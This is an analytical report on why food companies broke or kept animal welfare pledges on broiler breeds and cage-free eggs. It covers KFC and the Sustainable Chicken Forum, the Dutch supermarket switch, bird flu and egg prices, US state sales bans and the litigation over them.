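In 2019, KFC became the first fast-food chain in Britain to sign the Better Chicken Commitment (BCC). In November 2024, Ruth Edge, its head of sustainability in Britain and Ireland, told an industry conference that KFC would not switch breeds by 2026. "We're not saying we're never going to," she added, according to Restaurant Online's *KFC ‘remains committed’ to Better Chicken framework as it reneges on pledge* (2024). In 2023, only 0.7% of KFC's chickens in Britain and Ireland were of an approved breed. KFC left the breed figures out of its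 next progress report, as Foodservice Footprint's *KFC hides stats on slower-growing birds* noted.

Edge and her colleague Nicola Jutsum explained the decision to Ryan, the editor of the trade magazine *Poultry Business*. KFC buys cuts of chicken, so someone else must buy the rest of each bird. Suppose a slower-growing bird costs 50 pence more to raise and KFC takes half the meat. If the other buyers pay only the ordinary price, KFC has to cover the full 50 pence, which doubles the extra cost of every piece it sells. Supermarkets could solve this by paying more for the other half, but most have not changed breeds. Edge said KFC signed up "thinking other retailers would also sign up".

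She also mentioned carbon emissions, and Jutsum said that the company could pass only so much extra cost on to customers. KFC did promise to give its British and Irish chickens more space by 2026, but it set no date for the rest of its supply, nearly half of the total.

KFC's account of the supply problem is convincing, but KFC could have foreseen the problem in 2019, when it already bought cuts and most supermarkets had not signed. The company seems to have made an unconditional public promise while privately counting on its competitors to act.

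### The Sustainable Chicken Forum

In February 2026, eight companies that own or franchise 18 restaurant brands withdrew together from the BCC and launched the Sustainable Chicken Forum. The brands included KFC, Nando's, Burger King, Popeyes, Pizza Hut and Wagamama in Britain. The companies objected to the breed requirement. According to UKHospitality, slower-growing breeds produce 24.4% more greenhouse gas and need 34.5% more water, and switching to them across Europe could cut poultry production by up to 44%. The forum also argued that bird flu and refused planning applications for new barns had already made chicken scarce.

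These figures come from a report that the European poultry industry commissioned from the consultancy ADAS. The Wageningen study found a much smaller increase in carbon emissions, 6% at the farm and 11% after processing. The result depends heavily on the feed, since soy grown on recently cleared forest land adds far more carbon than soy from old farmland. The 44% figure is for a switch by all of Europe, presumably without new barns, and eight restaurant companies would need only a small part of that supply. But slower-growing birds eat more, so a company that also has a net-zero target has two promises that conflict.

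In their launch statement, the forum's members say much less about cost than KFC's managers did in 2024. They promise to keep improving welfare and to continue reporting, but they set no date or checkable figure. Some had already made a good deal of progress. Nando's, for example, had reached 92% on space, according to Foodservice Footprint, and had met four of the six requirements on the longer list.

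In March, Compassion in World Farming, The Humane League UK and the RSPCA asked the eight companies to return. In their open letter, quoted in *NGOs call out companies for backtracking on Better Chicken Commitments* (Waddell, 2026), they pointed out that companies could have more time if they could not meet the 2026 deadline. They also argued that other companies were already balancing welfare, cost and sustainability. A company that only needed more time could have asked for it, so the eight evidently did not want to be bound to change breeds at all.

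None of them appears to have rejoined by December 2026. Compassion in World Farming has since asked its supporters to email KFC, Wagamama and Nando's. Its appeal *Tell KFC to stop serving Frankenchickens* (the campaigners' name for fast-growing birds) says that KFC still holds to the pledge in many other markets. The Humane League UK now says it was wrong to expect broiler pledges to lead to change as quickly as cage-free pledges had, because few people know about fast-growing breeds. It plans to spend more on telling the public about them.

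### How the Dutch supermarkets switched

All the fresh chicken sold in Dutch supermarkets now comes from higher-welfare farms, according to Eurogroup for Animals' *Paving the way for higher welfare broiler breeds in the EU* (2024). British supermarkets are avoiding this change.

An earlier attempt to sell higher-welfare chicken had failed. Around 2008, supermarkets began selling Volwaard chicken, which came from slower-growing birds with more space and a covered outdoor area. It cost only a little more, but most shoppers chose ordinary chicken. Saatkamp, Vissers and colleagues (2019), in *Transition from Conventional Broiler Meat to Meat from Production Concepts*, used documents and interviews with four of the people involved to work out what happened next.

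From 2012, the campaign group Wakker Dier made the word *plofkip*, or "exploding chicken", famous in the Netherlands. It asked companies to stop using these birds, shaming those that refused and praising those that agreed. It started with baby food, airline meals and fast food, then moved on to supermarkets. Farmers, slaughterhouses and supermarkets responded by developing a bird that was cheaper than Volwaard but grew more slowly than an ordinary broiler. In 2014 and 2015, the supermarkets replaced ordinary fresh chicken with their own versions of this bird, and shoppers kept buying chicken.

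Dutch supermarkets and chicken producers first tried to act together. In 2013 they planned a shared standard, the "Chicken of Tomorrow", for 2020. They dropped the plan after the Dutch competition authority, ACM, objected in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*. ACM later said that shoppers would have paid more for a marginal improvement, and that supermarkets had since switched to more sustainable chicken on their own (*Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*). In 2021, Albert Heijn, the market leader, promised to sell only fresh chicken with at least one star under the stricter Beter Leven ("Better Life") label. By August, every other chain had promised to do the same by the end of 2023 (NL Times, *No more factory farm chickens in Dutch supermarkets by end 2023*, 2021).

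Saatkamp and colleagues attribute the shift to five things: an affordable alternative, some willingness among farmers and shoppers, the campaign, decisive supermarkets, and the removal of the cheaper chicken. One country's experience can't show that all five were necessary. The evidence is strongest for removing the cheaper chicken. Volwaard sold poorly next to ordinary chicken, but the one-star standard, which has much the same requirements, took over the whole market once ordinary chicken was gone, even though one-star chicken cost about 44% more to produce in 2017.

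The Dutch market's structure helped, since supermarkets sell about 90% of the country's fresh meat and only about five buyers purchase it for them. Farmers also had little to lose. According to Resource's *Ban on cut-price chicken may lead to successful food transition* (2021), the economist Peter van Horne found that they earned about the same under each system because the higher price covered their costs.

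The birds' health improved even under the first, weaker standard. About half of Dutch broilers had foot sores in 2011, compared with 15% to 20% by 2018 (DutchNews.nl, 2018). But fresh chicken for Dutch shoppers was only about 30% of the country's output when Saatkamp and colleagues wrote, and Wakker Dier said in 2018 that most of the exported birds were still fast-growing. Faunalytics is therefore wrong to write that the entire Dutch chicken industry has met the Beter Leven standard.

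### Why companies did better on eggs

Cost explains less of the difference than the restaurant companies suggest. Faunalytics reports that BCC chicken costs 6% to 22% more to produce, and cage-free eggs at least 8% to 19% more, so the two increases are similar. But chicken is most of what KFC sells, so KFC can't absorb the increase as easily as a hotel can absorb a higher price for eggs. That may be why chicken restaurants were so prominent in the British retreat.

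Having many requirements also lowers the fulfillment rate, because the rate doesn't count partial progress by companies like Nando's. But Nando's left because it objected to one requirement, not because there were too many.

Supply and law seem to matter more. Slower-growing birds were about 4% to 5% of British broilers in 2017, not far below the cage-free share of American hens when the egg pledges began. Cage-free hens now make up nearly half of the American flock, but slower-growing birds are only about 10% of British broilers by The Humane League UK's estimate, and 5% by the forum's. The big American grocers had pledged to buy cage-free eggs, though several fell short, and some states banned cages. Most British supermarkets never made a comparable pledge on breed, and no law required slower-growing breeds. Saatkamp and colleagues note that the EU's broiler rules limit crowding but not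 growth rate.

The Dutch case helps to separate these explanations because supermarkets there adopted an expensive standard with several requirements, even though no law forced them to. The main difference from Britain is that they all stopped selling the cheaper bird. Participation by the large grocers is therefore the best-supported explanation for fresh supermarket chicken. The evidence is weaker for restaurants, which buy cuts, often from abroad, and have to find someone to take the rest of the bird.

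## Bird flu, egg prices and weak demand as reasons for missing the deadline

American companies that missed their cage-free deadlines have mostly blamed bird flu, high prices or customers who would not pay more. Bird flu killed enough hens to slow the move to cage-free eggs across the country. But several large companies were already far behind when the outbreak began, and some of their competitors met their pledges during it.

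### The companies' case

Bird flu, or avian influenza, reached American poultry farms in February 2022. The strain kills almost every chicken it infects, and government policy is to kill the rest of an infected flock before the virus spreads. By April 2026 the country had lost 151.2 million laying hens this way, according to USDA's *Livestock, Dairy, and Poultry Outlook* (2026). That is about half the number of hens the country keeps at any one time.

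The Congressional Research Service's *The Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) Outbreak in Poultry, 2022-Present* (2025) reports that laying hens make up less than 4% of American poultry but 75% of the losses from bird flu. This may be because they live much longer than broilers and so have more time to catch the virus. A farm that loses its flock may wait up to 20 weeks for new hens to start laying. The country's average number of laying hens fell from 310 million in 2020 and 2021 to 296 million over the next three years.

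That is a drop of only 5%, but a small shortage can make eggs much more expensive because people keep buying them when the price rises. If shoppers buy 1% fewer eggs for every 10% rise in price, the price has to rise by about half before they buy 5% fewer. In the week ending February 21, 2025, wholesale eggs averaged $8.39 a dozen nationally, and cage-free eggs in California averaged $10.07. A grocer who bought at the national price and sold at that month's average retail price of $5.90 would have lost about $2.50 on every carton. The retail price reached a record $6.23 in March.

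The companies argue that they could not stop selling the cheapest eggs when many customers were already struggling with the price, and that customers who wanted caged eggs could buy them from a competitor. Some add that there were not enough cage-free eggs to replace the caged ones.

The table combines retail prices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as given in GetFoodFacts' *Egg prices* (2026), with USDA estimates of the flock at the end of each year.

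| Year | Average price per dozen | Highest month | Caged hens (millions) | Cage-free hens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.67 | $1.83 | 219.4 | 111.1 |
| 2022 | $2.86 | $4.25 | 211.7 | 106.0 |
| 2023 | $2.80 | $4.82 | 197.7 | 123.9 |
| 2024 | $3.17 | $4.15 | 190.7 | 120.2 |
| 2025 | $4.25 | $6.23 | 166.0 | 140.5 |
| 2026 | $2.31 (to August) | $2.58 | 169.4 (March) | 146.4 (March) |

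Eggs are now cheap again. The New York wholesale price averaged 68 cents a dozen in April 2026. After an outbreak in Utah, it rose to $1.12 in July, still $2.30 less than a year earlier, according to USDA's August *Livestock, Dairy, and Poultry Outlook* (2026). Shoppers paid $2.27 a dozen on average in August. High prices can't explain why a company still hasn't switched, though they can explain why it didn't in early 2025.

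### Who was behind before the outbreak

Walmart and Kroger gave up on their 2025 targets in 2022, when the bird flu outbreak was less than a year old and record egg prices were more than two years away. *Walmart, Kroger Fall Behind on Cage-Free Egg Pledges* (Demetrakakes, 2022) reports that Walmart cited cost and availability. Kroger blamed "the current rate of supplier transition and our customers' demand for affordability", and said that the share of customers buying cage-free eggs had grown slowly. The article does not list bird flu among either company's reasons.

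Cage-free eggs made up about 20% of egg sales at Walmart stores by then, more than six years into a plan meant to take less than ten. The big chains had informally planned to switch together in January 2026, so a low share at that point does not prove that Walmart never meant to keep its pledge. But cage-free barns take two to three years to build, so farmers needed firm orders by about the start of 2023 to have the eggs ready, and Walmart and Kroger backed out just when they should have been placing those orders.

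Lewis Bollard makes the same point about two other companies in Open Philanthropy's *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* (2025). The distributor US Foods blamed "market forces outside our control", especially bird flu, and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A also blamed bird flu, but neither had made much progress before the outbreak. In *The 2025 Eggsposé* (2025), The Humane League concedes that bird flu caused real setbacks, but argues that the companies had ten years and that bird flu was not an obstacle for most of them.

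Target has a better case on timing. Cage-free eggs made up about 70% of its egg sales in 2023, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Activists pressure Target to set new goal* (2025), so it had kept making progress well into the outbreak. In 2024, Target said it would miss its deadline because bird flu had wiped out flocks that supplied its own brand, Good & Gather. It also said that customers were not accepting higher prices, which is harder to believe because most of the eggs it sold were already cage-free.

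### Whether cage-free flocks were hit harder

Hens in cage-free barns have more contact with droppings and with each other, and some egg producers Caputo and colleagues interviewed thought this made disease more likely. But the national figures don't show that bird flu mostly struck cage-free farms. The companies would have a much stronger case if it had.

In 2025, bird flu had killed 10.8% of both caged and cage-free hens in the US by April, excluding organic farms, according to The Poultry Site's *Bird flu wipes out over 30 million US laying hens in 2025* (2025). By late September, the losses had risen to 11.8% of caged hens and 14.6% of cage-free hens, according to USDA figures. Nearly all the hens that died between those two counts were in Arizona, so a few outbreaks in one state caused most of the difference. In the first three months of 2026, losses were higher among caged hens, at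 7.8% compared with 1.8% for cage-free hens.

Combined losses over the two periods, which exclude the last quarter of 2025, equal about 19% of the caged hens and 17% of the cage-free hens alive at the start of 2025. The virus can kill millions of birds on a single site, so these percentages depend heavily on which farms it reaches and are not good evidence that either kind of housing is safer.

Some regions did lose a large part of their cage-free supply. California, which allows only cage-free eggs, lost 4.1 million hens between April 2024 and April 2025, according to Zootecnica International's *The U.S. poultry industry under stress*. A company that depended on Californian farms could truthfully have said that its suppliers had no eggs.

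Nationally, though, the non-organic cage-free flock grew by 15.5% between January and September 2025, the worst year for egg prices, while the caged flock shrank by 9.5%. Farmers were evidently still opening cage-free barns and refilling them after outbreaks.

Bird flu may still have slowed this growth considerably. In the three years before the outbreak, the country added about 17 million cage-free hens a year. Over the next four years it added about 7 million a year, and the cage-free flock shrank in 2022 and 2024. If the earlier pace had continued, the country would have had about 179 million cage-free hens at the end of 2025 instead of 140.5 million.

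But Šimčikas estimated that meeting all the American pledges would have taken about 223 million hens, so the country would have been 44 million short even without the slowdown. The actual gap was about 82 million, so on this rough calculation bird flu accounts for a little under half of it. The share could be smaller, because farmers also had fewer reasons to build once Walmart and Kroger had backed out, or larger, if companies would have sped up near the deadline without bird flu.

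### What the producers expected

Advocates often cite a survey of the 40 largest American egg producers, published in January 2025. Bollard reports that 49% expected no shortage of cage-free eggs that year or the next, and 48% expected only brief ones. Those producers keep nearly all of the country's hens, and only three of the 40 had no cage-free hens, according to The Humane League.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bird flu killed 30 million hens in January and February 2025, probably after most of the producers had answered. More importantly, producers who expect no shortage are comparing supply with the orders they expect. Producers had been saying since 2022 that the pledges would not be met, and by 2025 Walmart and Kroger had publicly given up on meeting theirs. Producers who assumed that both would keep buying caged eggs could easily expect enough cage-free eggs for everyone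 else.

The country had about 120 million cage-free hens when the survey came out, too few for every company to keep its pledge at once. But almost any single company could probably have found more cage-free eggs if it had been willing to pay. Lack of supply is therefore a fair explanation for the failure of the industry as a whole, but a poor one for most individual companies. Producers had not built more cage-free barns partly because these companies had not ordered the eggs.

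### Production costs and shelf prices

Bollard's strongest evidence is about prices. In May 2025, he says, cage-free eggs cost American farmers 19 cents a dozen more to produce than caged eggs. At a Target in Chicago, the cheapest cage-free dozen was $4.69 and the cheapest caged dozen was $2.99, a difference of $1.70. In neighboring Michigan, where stores may not sell caged eggs, Target sold a cage-free dozen for $2.99. He found the same pattern at every other supermarket chain he checked. The chains charged between $1 (Kroger) and $2.50 (Publix) extra for cage-free eggs where they could sell both kinds.

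The 19-cent figure may be too low. Bollard does not say whether it includes the cost of new barns, and Caputo and colleagues cite research that found cage-free eggs cost 36% more to produce than caged eggs when construction is included. If a caged dozen cost $1 to produce, the difference would be 36 cents. Even then, production costs would explain only about a fifth of the difference in retail prices in Chicago.

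The rest is probably mostly profit from shoppers who are willing to pay more. Suppose a store sells 70 cage-free and 30 caged cartons at the Chicago prices, for $418 in all. If it sold 100 cage-free cartons at the Michigan price, it would take in $299, which is $119 less, and the eggs would cost about $6 more to produce. Keeping the pledge would be expensive for this store, almost entirely because it could no longer charge some customers extra. It could recover some of the money by selling more organic or pasture-raised eggs, as Bollard says stores do in states like Michigan.

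This explanation also fits how quickly the price difference changes, since farmers' costs don't change that fast. In one week of September 2025, supermarkets advertised cage-free eggs at an average of $2.73 a dozen and caged eggs at $2.87, according to USDA. In March 2026 the advertised difference fell from $1.41 to 52 cents in a single week. However, advertised prices are often special offers, and they didn't help anyone trying to switch at the height of the shortage, when cage-free eggs were advertised at an average of $7.99 a dozen in late February 2025.

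### Farmers' fear of unsold eggs

High prices should have given farmers the money to build cage-free barns, and large egg companies reported record profits. Some of those profits may have come from price-fixing rather than bird flu. In June 2026 the producers Cal-Maine, Versova and Hickman's agreed to pay $3.3 million and donate 53 million eggs to settle a price-fixing investigation by the Justice Department and 17 states. New York's attorney general said they had coordinated for years to push up a daily price index, according to The Poultry Site's *Egg producers settle US price-fixing probe for $3.3M* (2026). Cal-Maine denied wrongdoing.

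But farmers had good reason to doubt that the boom would last. They tend to restock with too many hens after an outbreak, and Egg-News (2025) points to gluts and low prices in 2016 and early 2023. The slump after 2016 had already left many of them with cage-free eggs they couldn't sell at a premium. Prices have now slumped again. The American Farm Bureau Federation (2026) estimates that farmers' share of each dollar shoppers spent on eggs fell from a record high of 82.8 cents in 2025 to a record low of 37.6 cents in early 2026. For an average dozen, the amount farmers received fell from about $3.50 to less than 90 cents.

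A farmer who borrowed to build an aviary in 2025 because egg prices were high would now be in trouble unless he had a contract. Cage-free contracts often protect against this by tying the price to the farmer's costs. The producers that Caputo and colleagues surveyed sold about half their cage-free eggs under such contracts, compared with 29% of their caged eggs. They expected nearly the same return on investment from both systems, a little over 10%. Farmers' caution is therefore a reason for companies to offer contracts, and does little to excuse companies that didn't.

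### Customers who choose the cheaper carton

The claim about customers is partly true. When a store sells both caged and cage-free eggs, many people buy the caged ones, and one producer Caputo and colleagues interviewed said that egg sales fell significantly at retailers that removed them. Some states also limit the purchase of cage-free eggs with federal food benefits, which gives grocers there a decent reason to keep some caged eggs. But that would justify stocking only one caged product for customers who rely on those benefits, and it doesn't explain why most of the eggs at Walmart still come from caged hens.

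Bollard replies that customers want cheap eggs, not caged ones, and that supermarkets refuse to label the cartons as "caged". Michigan prices support his argument, since shoppers there were paying $2.99 for cage-free eggs. But those shoppers couldn't buy caged eggs at a nearby store instead. A grocer acting alone in Illinois could match that price only by giving up the higher profit on its cage-free eggs, and a competitor could still undercut it by selling caged eggs for less. The chains face a real competitive problem, but they could have foreseen it when they pledged.

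### Is Chick-fil-A's reason an excuse?

Chick-fil-A promised in 2016 to use only cage-free eggs by the end of 2026. The company now says on its website that meeting the deadline is "uncertain due to numerous industry dynamics" and the effects of bird flu "over the past several months", according to Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge* (2026). It would not comment further.

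The timing of a stall helps show whether an explanation like this is right. If bird flu was to blame, a company should have been doing well until 2022, slipped, then recovered as farmers restocked. Costco comes close to this pattern, since it had nearly met its pledge before bird flu set it back by five percentage points. Chick-fil-A had made little progress before the outbreak, if Bollard is right, and it does not disclose what share of its eggs is cage-free now.

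The company's explanation is also out of date. Bollard had already quoted its phrase about "industry dynamics" in May 2025, when prices had just peaked and the company still had 19 months left. By March 2026, "the past several months" no longer described a crisis. Agri-Pulse's *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases* (2026) reports that the cage-free flock was 16% larger than a year before and bird flu cases were down 45%.

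McDonald's and Starbucks, like Chick-fil-A, sell eggs mainly in breakfast sandwiches, where the extra cost of a cage-free egg is small. Both have finished switching to cage-free eggs, and McDonald's did so two years early, after the outbreak had begun. Walmart has a stronger case than Chick-fil-A. Amazon and Whole Foods sell only cage-free eggs, but Aldi, which competes with Walmart more closely on price, still sells eggs from caged hens, so Walmart has some grounds for saying that going first would be risky.

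A company with a temporary problem should be able to say when the problem will end. Replacing a flock takes months and building a barn takes two or three years, so a delay caused by bird flu should last about that long. Ahold Delhaize postponed its deadline by seven years. Kroger set a date of 2030 but lowered its goal to 70%, and Walmart set no new date. Target had not set one by July 2025, though it later announced a plan.

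Chick-fil-A made little early progress and has not set a new deadline, while some competitors finished, so its mention of bird flu looks much more like an excuse than a reason. The company could easily show otherwise by publishing its cage-free percentage for each year since 2016. If the figure rose until 2022 and then dropped, bird flu would be a believable explanation.

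## US state laws behind the pledges

A state ban on selling caged eggs lets a grocer keep its cage-free pledge without losing customers to cheaper competitors, because every store in the state must comply from the same day. The lack of cheaper caged eggs is probably why Target's cage-free eggs cost much less in Michigan than in Chicago.

A state ban on selling caged eggs also gives farmers a more reliable market than a company pledge does. Kroger could lower its cage-free target by publishing a new one, and its suppliers had no say. A ban sustains demand for cage-free eggs for as long as the law lasts, whichever companies sell them. As of December 2026, seven states, with about 23% of the US population between them, ban the sale of caged eggs.

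### Banning the cage and banning the egg

A state can forbid farmers to keep hens in cages, forbid stores to sell eggs from caged hens, or do both. Utah and Rhode Island ban only keeping hens in cages. A supermarket in Salt Lake City can still sell eggs from caged hens in Iowa. Utah's farmers therefore compete with farms that have lower costs, and the supermarket has no more reason to keep a cage-free pledge than it had before the ban.

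A state's sales ban also affects farms in other states that sell there. California has no authority over a barn in Iowa, but it can decide which eggs a store in Los Angeles may sell. An Iowa farmer who wants to supply that store must keep the hens that lay those eggs cage-free, but can still cage other hens and sell their eggs elsewhere.

According to Shields and colleagues, opponents blocked a federal bill on crates for veal calves in 1989, so advocates focused on states where citizens can put a law to a public vote. Florida voters banned gestation crates for pigs in 2002. California voters followed in 2008 with Proposition 2, which required enough room for an animal to lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs and turn around.

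Proposition 2 was worded so vaguely that some farmers complied by installing enriched cages, according to *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023). In 2010 the legislature extended the same standard to all eggs sold in the state from 2015, but enriched cages remained legal. Proposition 12, which 63% of voters approved in 2018, banned cages of every kind and covered eggs from other states. It also required at least 144 square inches of floor for each hen, about twice what a hen gets in a typical battery cage. Massachusetts voters had approved a similar sales ban in 2016, with 77% in favor.

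The table gives the date each ban took effect and each state's share of the population in the 2020 census.

| State | Ban on selling caged eggs began | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| California | End of 2021 | 11.9% |
| Massachusetts | 2022 | 2.1% |
| Washington | January 2024 | 2.3% |
| Oregon | January 2024 | 1.3% |
| Nevada | January 2024 | 0.9% |
| Michigan | December 2024 | 3.0% |
| Colorado | January 2025 | 1.7% |

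### Delays in Nevada and Arizona

When egg prices reached record levels in 2025, Nevada's Republican governor suspended the state's ban on caged eggs for 120 days, according to Open Philanthropy. The suspension let stores bring in caged eggs during the shortage, but it was too short to persuade any farmer to reinstall cages.

Arizona retreated much further. In 2022, its Department of Agriculture adopted a rule that would have required cage-free housing and banned the sale of caged eggs from January 2025, exempting producers with fewer than 20,000 hens. The Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1721*, a summary of a bill that would have stopped the department from setting any housing standards for hens, lists the delays that followed. The department postponed the standards to 2026 in May 2024, and to 2027 that November. In March 2025, Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, told it to wait until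 2034. She vetoed the bill.

These delays were unfair to farmers who had taken the rule seriously. A farmer aiming for January 2025 had probably spent most of the money for a new barn before the first postponement. The postponement helped competitors who had not started.

The rule now seems to be dead. Grant Krueger, who owns five restaurants in Tucson, sued the state over it with the help of two legal groups that oppose what they see as excessive regulation. The department had estimated that the rule would add between 1 and 3.25 cents to the cost of an egg, or $2.71 to $8.79 per person each year (Pacific Legal Foundation, *State lawsuit filed to end illegal agency rulemaking*). Krueger's case rested on the department's authority rather than on the cost. His lawyers argued at a hearing in September 2026 that only the legislature could make such a policy and that it had never authorized the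 department to do so (Goldwater Institute, *Eggs with a Side of Separation of Powers*, 2026). The state's lawyers acknowledged in the *Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the department had not been enforcing the rule.

On November 2, 2026, Judge Scott Blaney struck down Arizona's cage-free egg rule. He rejected the department's claim to broad regulatory authority, according to *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule* (Fischer, 2026). The decision should not endanger the bans in the other seven states, because voters or legislators passed them.

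### The Supreme Court, the Justice Department and Congress

Pork producers posed the most serious early threat to the sales bans. Proposition 12 also covers pork, and California raises few pigs, so the producers argued that the state was in effect regulating farms elsewhere and that the Constitution leaves trade between states to Congress. In 2023 a divided Supreme Court upheld the law (The Pig Site, *From ballot box to Supreme Court*). A state may therefore set welfare standards for food sold within its borders, at least if it holds its own farmers to the same standards.

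Opponents have kept looking for other grounds to challenge Prop 12. Triumph Foods, a Missouri pork company, brought its own suit. A court dismissed most of its claims in July 2026 but let the case continue, according to Neeley's *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling* (2026).

In July 2025 the Justice Department sued California over its egg standards, arguing that the federal Egg Products Inspection Act overrides them and that the standards had raised egg prices for families nationwide. Judge Mark Scarsi dismissed the case in March 2026 because the department had not shown that the laws injured the federal government itself, as a plaintiff must before a court will consider its arguments. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Tosses DOJ's Lawsuit Against California's Egg Law* that Scarsi gave the department two weeks to try again.

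The federal government has since had more success in California. By early October, a federal judge there had refused to dismiss its suit but allowed the state to appeal immediately on whether the government can sue, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*. In the same period, Judge Jane Beckering dismissed a similar federal suit against Michigan for lack of standing, writing that the federal act "does not regulate how states may legislate", according to Arney (2026), *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg law*.

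Neither court has decided whether a state sales ban conflicts with the federal act. If a higher court finds that it does, the other bans would probably be at risk too. But farms might change less than the law. Michigan's poultry trade group says all eggs produced in the state are already cage-free (Heslip 2026, *Trump administration's challenge to Michigan cage-free law dismissed*). Farmers who have paid for aviaries have little reason to tear them out, though they may lose sales to caged eggs from elsewhere.

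Congress could override the state laws without a court ruling. In 2025 Secretary of Agriculture Brooke Rollins urged it to override those on caged eggs. The Save Our Bacon Act, the proposal that got furthest, would have stopped states from applying their confinement standards to meat from other states. The House put nearly identical language into section 12006 of its 2026 farm bill, which renews agricultural programs, according to *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, an appeal by opponents. Another appeal, Compassion in World Farming's *Urgent*, says the measure targeted standards for meat and dairy products, so it may not have affected egg laws. Passing it would still have shown that Congress was willing to override a state's welfare standards.

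The Senate Agriculture Committee left the override out of its own farm bill in September, according to Animal Wellness Action's *Senate Agriculture Committee Moves Ahead with Partisan Farm Bill* (2026). Late in the year, Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* announced the defeat of the Save Our Bacon Act. The seven sales bans have survived so far, but farmers deciding whether to build for the California market still have to consider the pending appeal.

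### A study of 44 countries

Companies were trying to meet their pledges while these laws took effect, so it is hard to tell whether the pledges or the laws moved hens out of cages. Mendez and Peacock's paper is the most careful attempt to separate the two effects. It estimates that each new pledge raises a country's cage-free share by 0.035 percentage points. Mendez and Peacock now work at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, but they planned the study at the research arm of The Humane League, which campaigns for pledges. They published their analysis plan in advance, which limits how much their hopes could have influenced the result.

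The data cover 44 countries from 2006 to 2018. For each year, they include the share of hens in cage-free housing, the number of pledges companies had made by then, whether a law against cages was in force, and how many birds had died because of bird flu.

Mendez and Peacock estimated whether a country's cage-free share rises as it gains pledges. Simply comparing countries would be misleading, because a country whose shoppers are rich and care about hens may have many pledges and many cage-free hens even if the pledges did nothing. They therefore used a correlated random effects model, which includes each country's own averages over the period to adjust for lasting differences between countries. The model also adjusts for changes that affected all the countries in the same year.

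A second problem is that companies may pledge because farmers are already building cage-free barns. To check for this, Mendez and Peacock used pressure campaigns as what economists call an instrument. Campaigns lead to pledges, about 4.5 more for each additional campaign in their data, but they target food companies, not farmers. If campaigns affect barn construction only through pledges, they can help show whether barn construction was also leading to pledges. Mendez and Peacock found no sign that it was, so they left the campaigns out of their main estimate.

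The estimated effect of one pledge on the cage-free share has a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. At the central estimate, the 16 pledges Canada gained in 2017 would move about 147,000 hens out of cages. If the same interval applies to the United States, 300 pledges would account for 3 to 18 points of the 40-point rise in the American cage-free share since 2015.

The estimate for laws is much less precise. The central figure is 0.04 points, which Mendez and Peacock call similar to the effect of a pledge. But the interval runs from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 5.8, so the result is compatible with laws helping a great deal, having no effect, or doing harm. One reason the interval is so wide is that most of the laws in the data took effect in the same year, 2012, when the European Union banned battery cages but not enriched ones.

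The choice of model matters even more. Mendez and Peacock sensibly preferred one that keeps the predicted cage-free share between 0% and 100%. In their simpler linear models, the effect of a pledge fell to 0.014 points and was no longer statistically significant, while a law raised the cage-free share by a statistically significant 5.2 points. A reader who trusted the linear models would conclude that laws work and that the evidence for pledges is weak.

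The study has other limits, most of which Mendez and Peacock acknowledge. They had no price data for most countries and did not account for company size. Their model also can't control for influences that change within a country over time. If people become more concerned about hens, companies may make more pledges and farmers may build more cage-free barns, and the estimated effect of the pledges would then include barns that the concern produced. Campaigners may also choose countries where concern is already growing, which would weaken the test for reverse causation. The data end before most pledges came due and before any of the seven state bans on caged eggs took effect. Mendez and Peacock say they have "moderate confidence" in their findings, which seems about right for the claim that pledges had some effect but too high for the exact size of that effect.

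### How much of the American growth came from law

By a rough calculation, the state bans can explain at most a little over half of the growth in cage-free hens since 2015. The country had about 316 million hens in March 2026, of which 146 million were cage-free. If people eat about the same number of eggs everywhere, the seven states with bans need about 74 million hens, or half of the cage-free total. Perhaps 6% of the eggs in those states would have been cage-free anyway, the national share in 2015. The bans would then explain about 70 million of the 129 million cage-free hens added since that year.

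That is probably too high, because laws and pledges often cover the same eggs. McDonald's would have bought cage-free eggs for its California restaurants even without Proposition 12. The laws also don't cover every food that contains egg. Even so, the calculation leaves about 60 million additional hens whose eggs no state law required anyone to buy. Pledges and shoppers' preferences must account for most of those.

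State laws may explain more of the progress at the grocers that fell furthest behind. Lewis Bollard listed seven companies, including Walmart, Kroger and Target, that were well short of their pledges but seemed to be at least 25% cage-free. He added that this progress "may be mainly due to laws" in the seven states.

Walmart's figures support him. The cage-free share of its egg sales rose from 21% in figures published in early 2023 to 30.4% in January 2026. Five of the bans took effect in between, in states with 9.3% of the US population. If those states accounted for the same share of Walmart's egg sales, and 21% of the eggs it sold there were already cage-free, the bans alone would have raised its national figure by about seven percentage points, out of an actual rise of about nine. Walmart's stores are not spread evenly across the country, so the true number could be higher or lower. Still,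 the company seems to have made little progress in those three years beyond what the law required.

State laws alone don't explain Target's shift to cage-free eggs. About 70% of its egg sales were cage-free in 2023, when only California and Massachusetts, which have 14% of the US population, had bans in force. Sam's Club, at 67%, is also far beyond what the laws require. Both companies broke their pledges too, but they had changed a good deal of their buying voluntarily.

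Supporters of pledges can reply that pledges helped to pass the laws. An egg producer who has already built cage-free barns for McDonald's has less to lose from a ban, and may want one because it forces competitors to pay the same costs. The timing is consistent with this. Before 2015, California was the only one of the seven states with a law on eggs from other states, and that law allowed enriched cages. Legislators in Washington, Oregon, Michigan, Colorado and Nevada passed their bans between 2019 and 2021, after the main wave of pledges.

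Pacific Legal Foundation, which fought Arizona's rule, says the state's leading egg producers asked for it to avoid a ballot measure on terms they couldn't control. Fear of a stricter law may therefore have mattered more than any pledge. No one seems to have shown that producers stopped opposing a ban because their customers had pledged.

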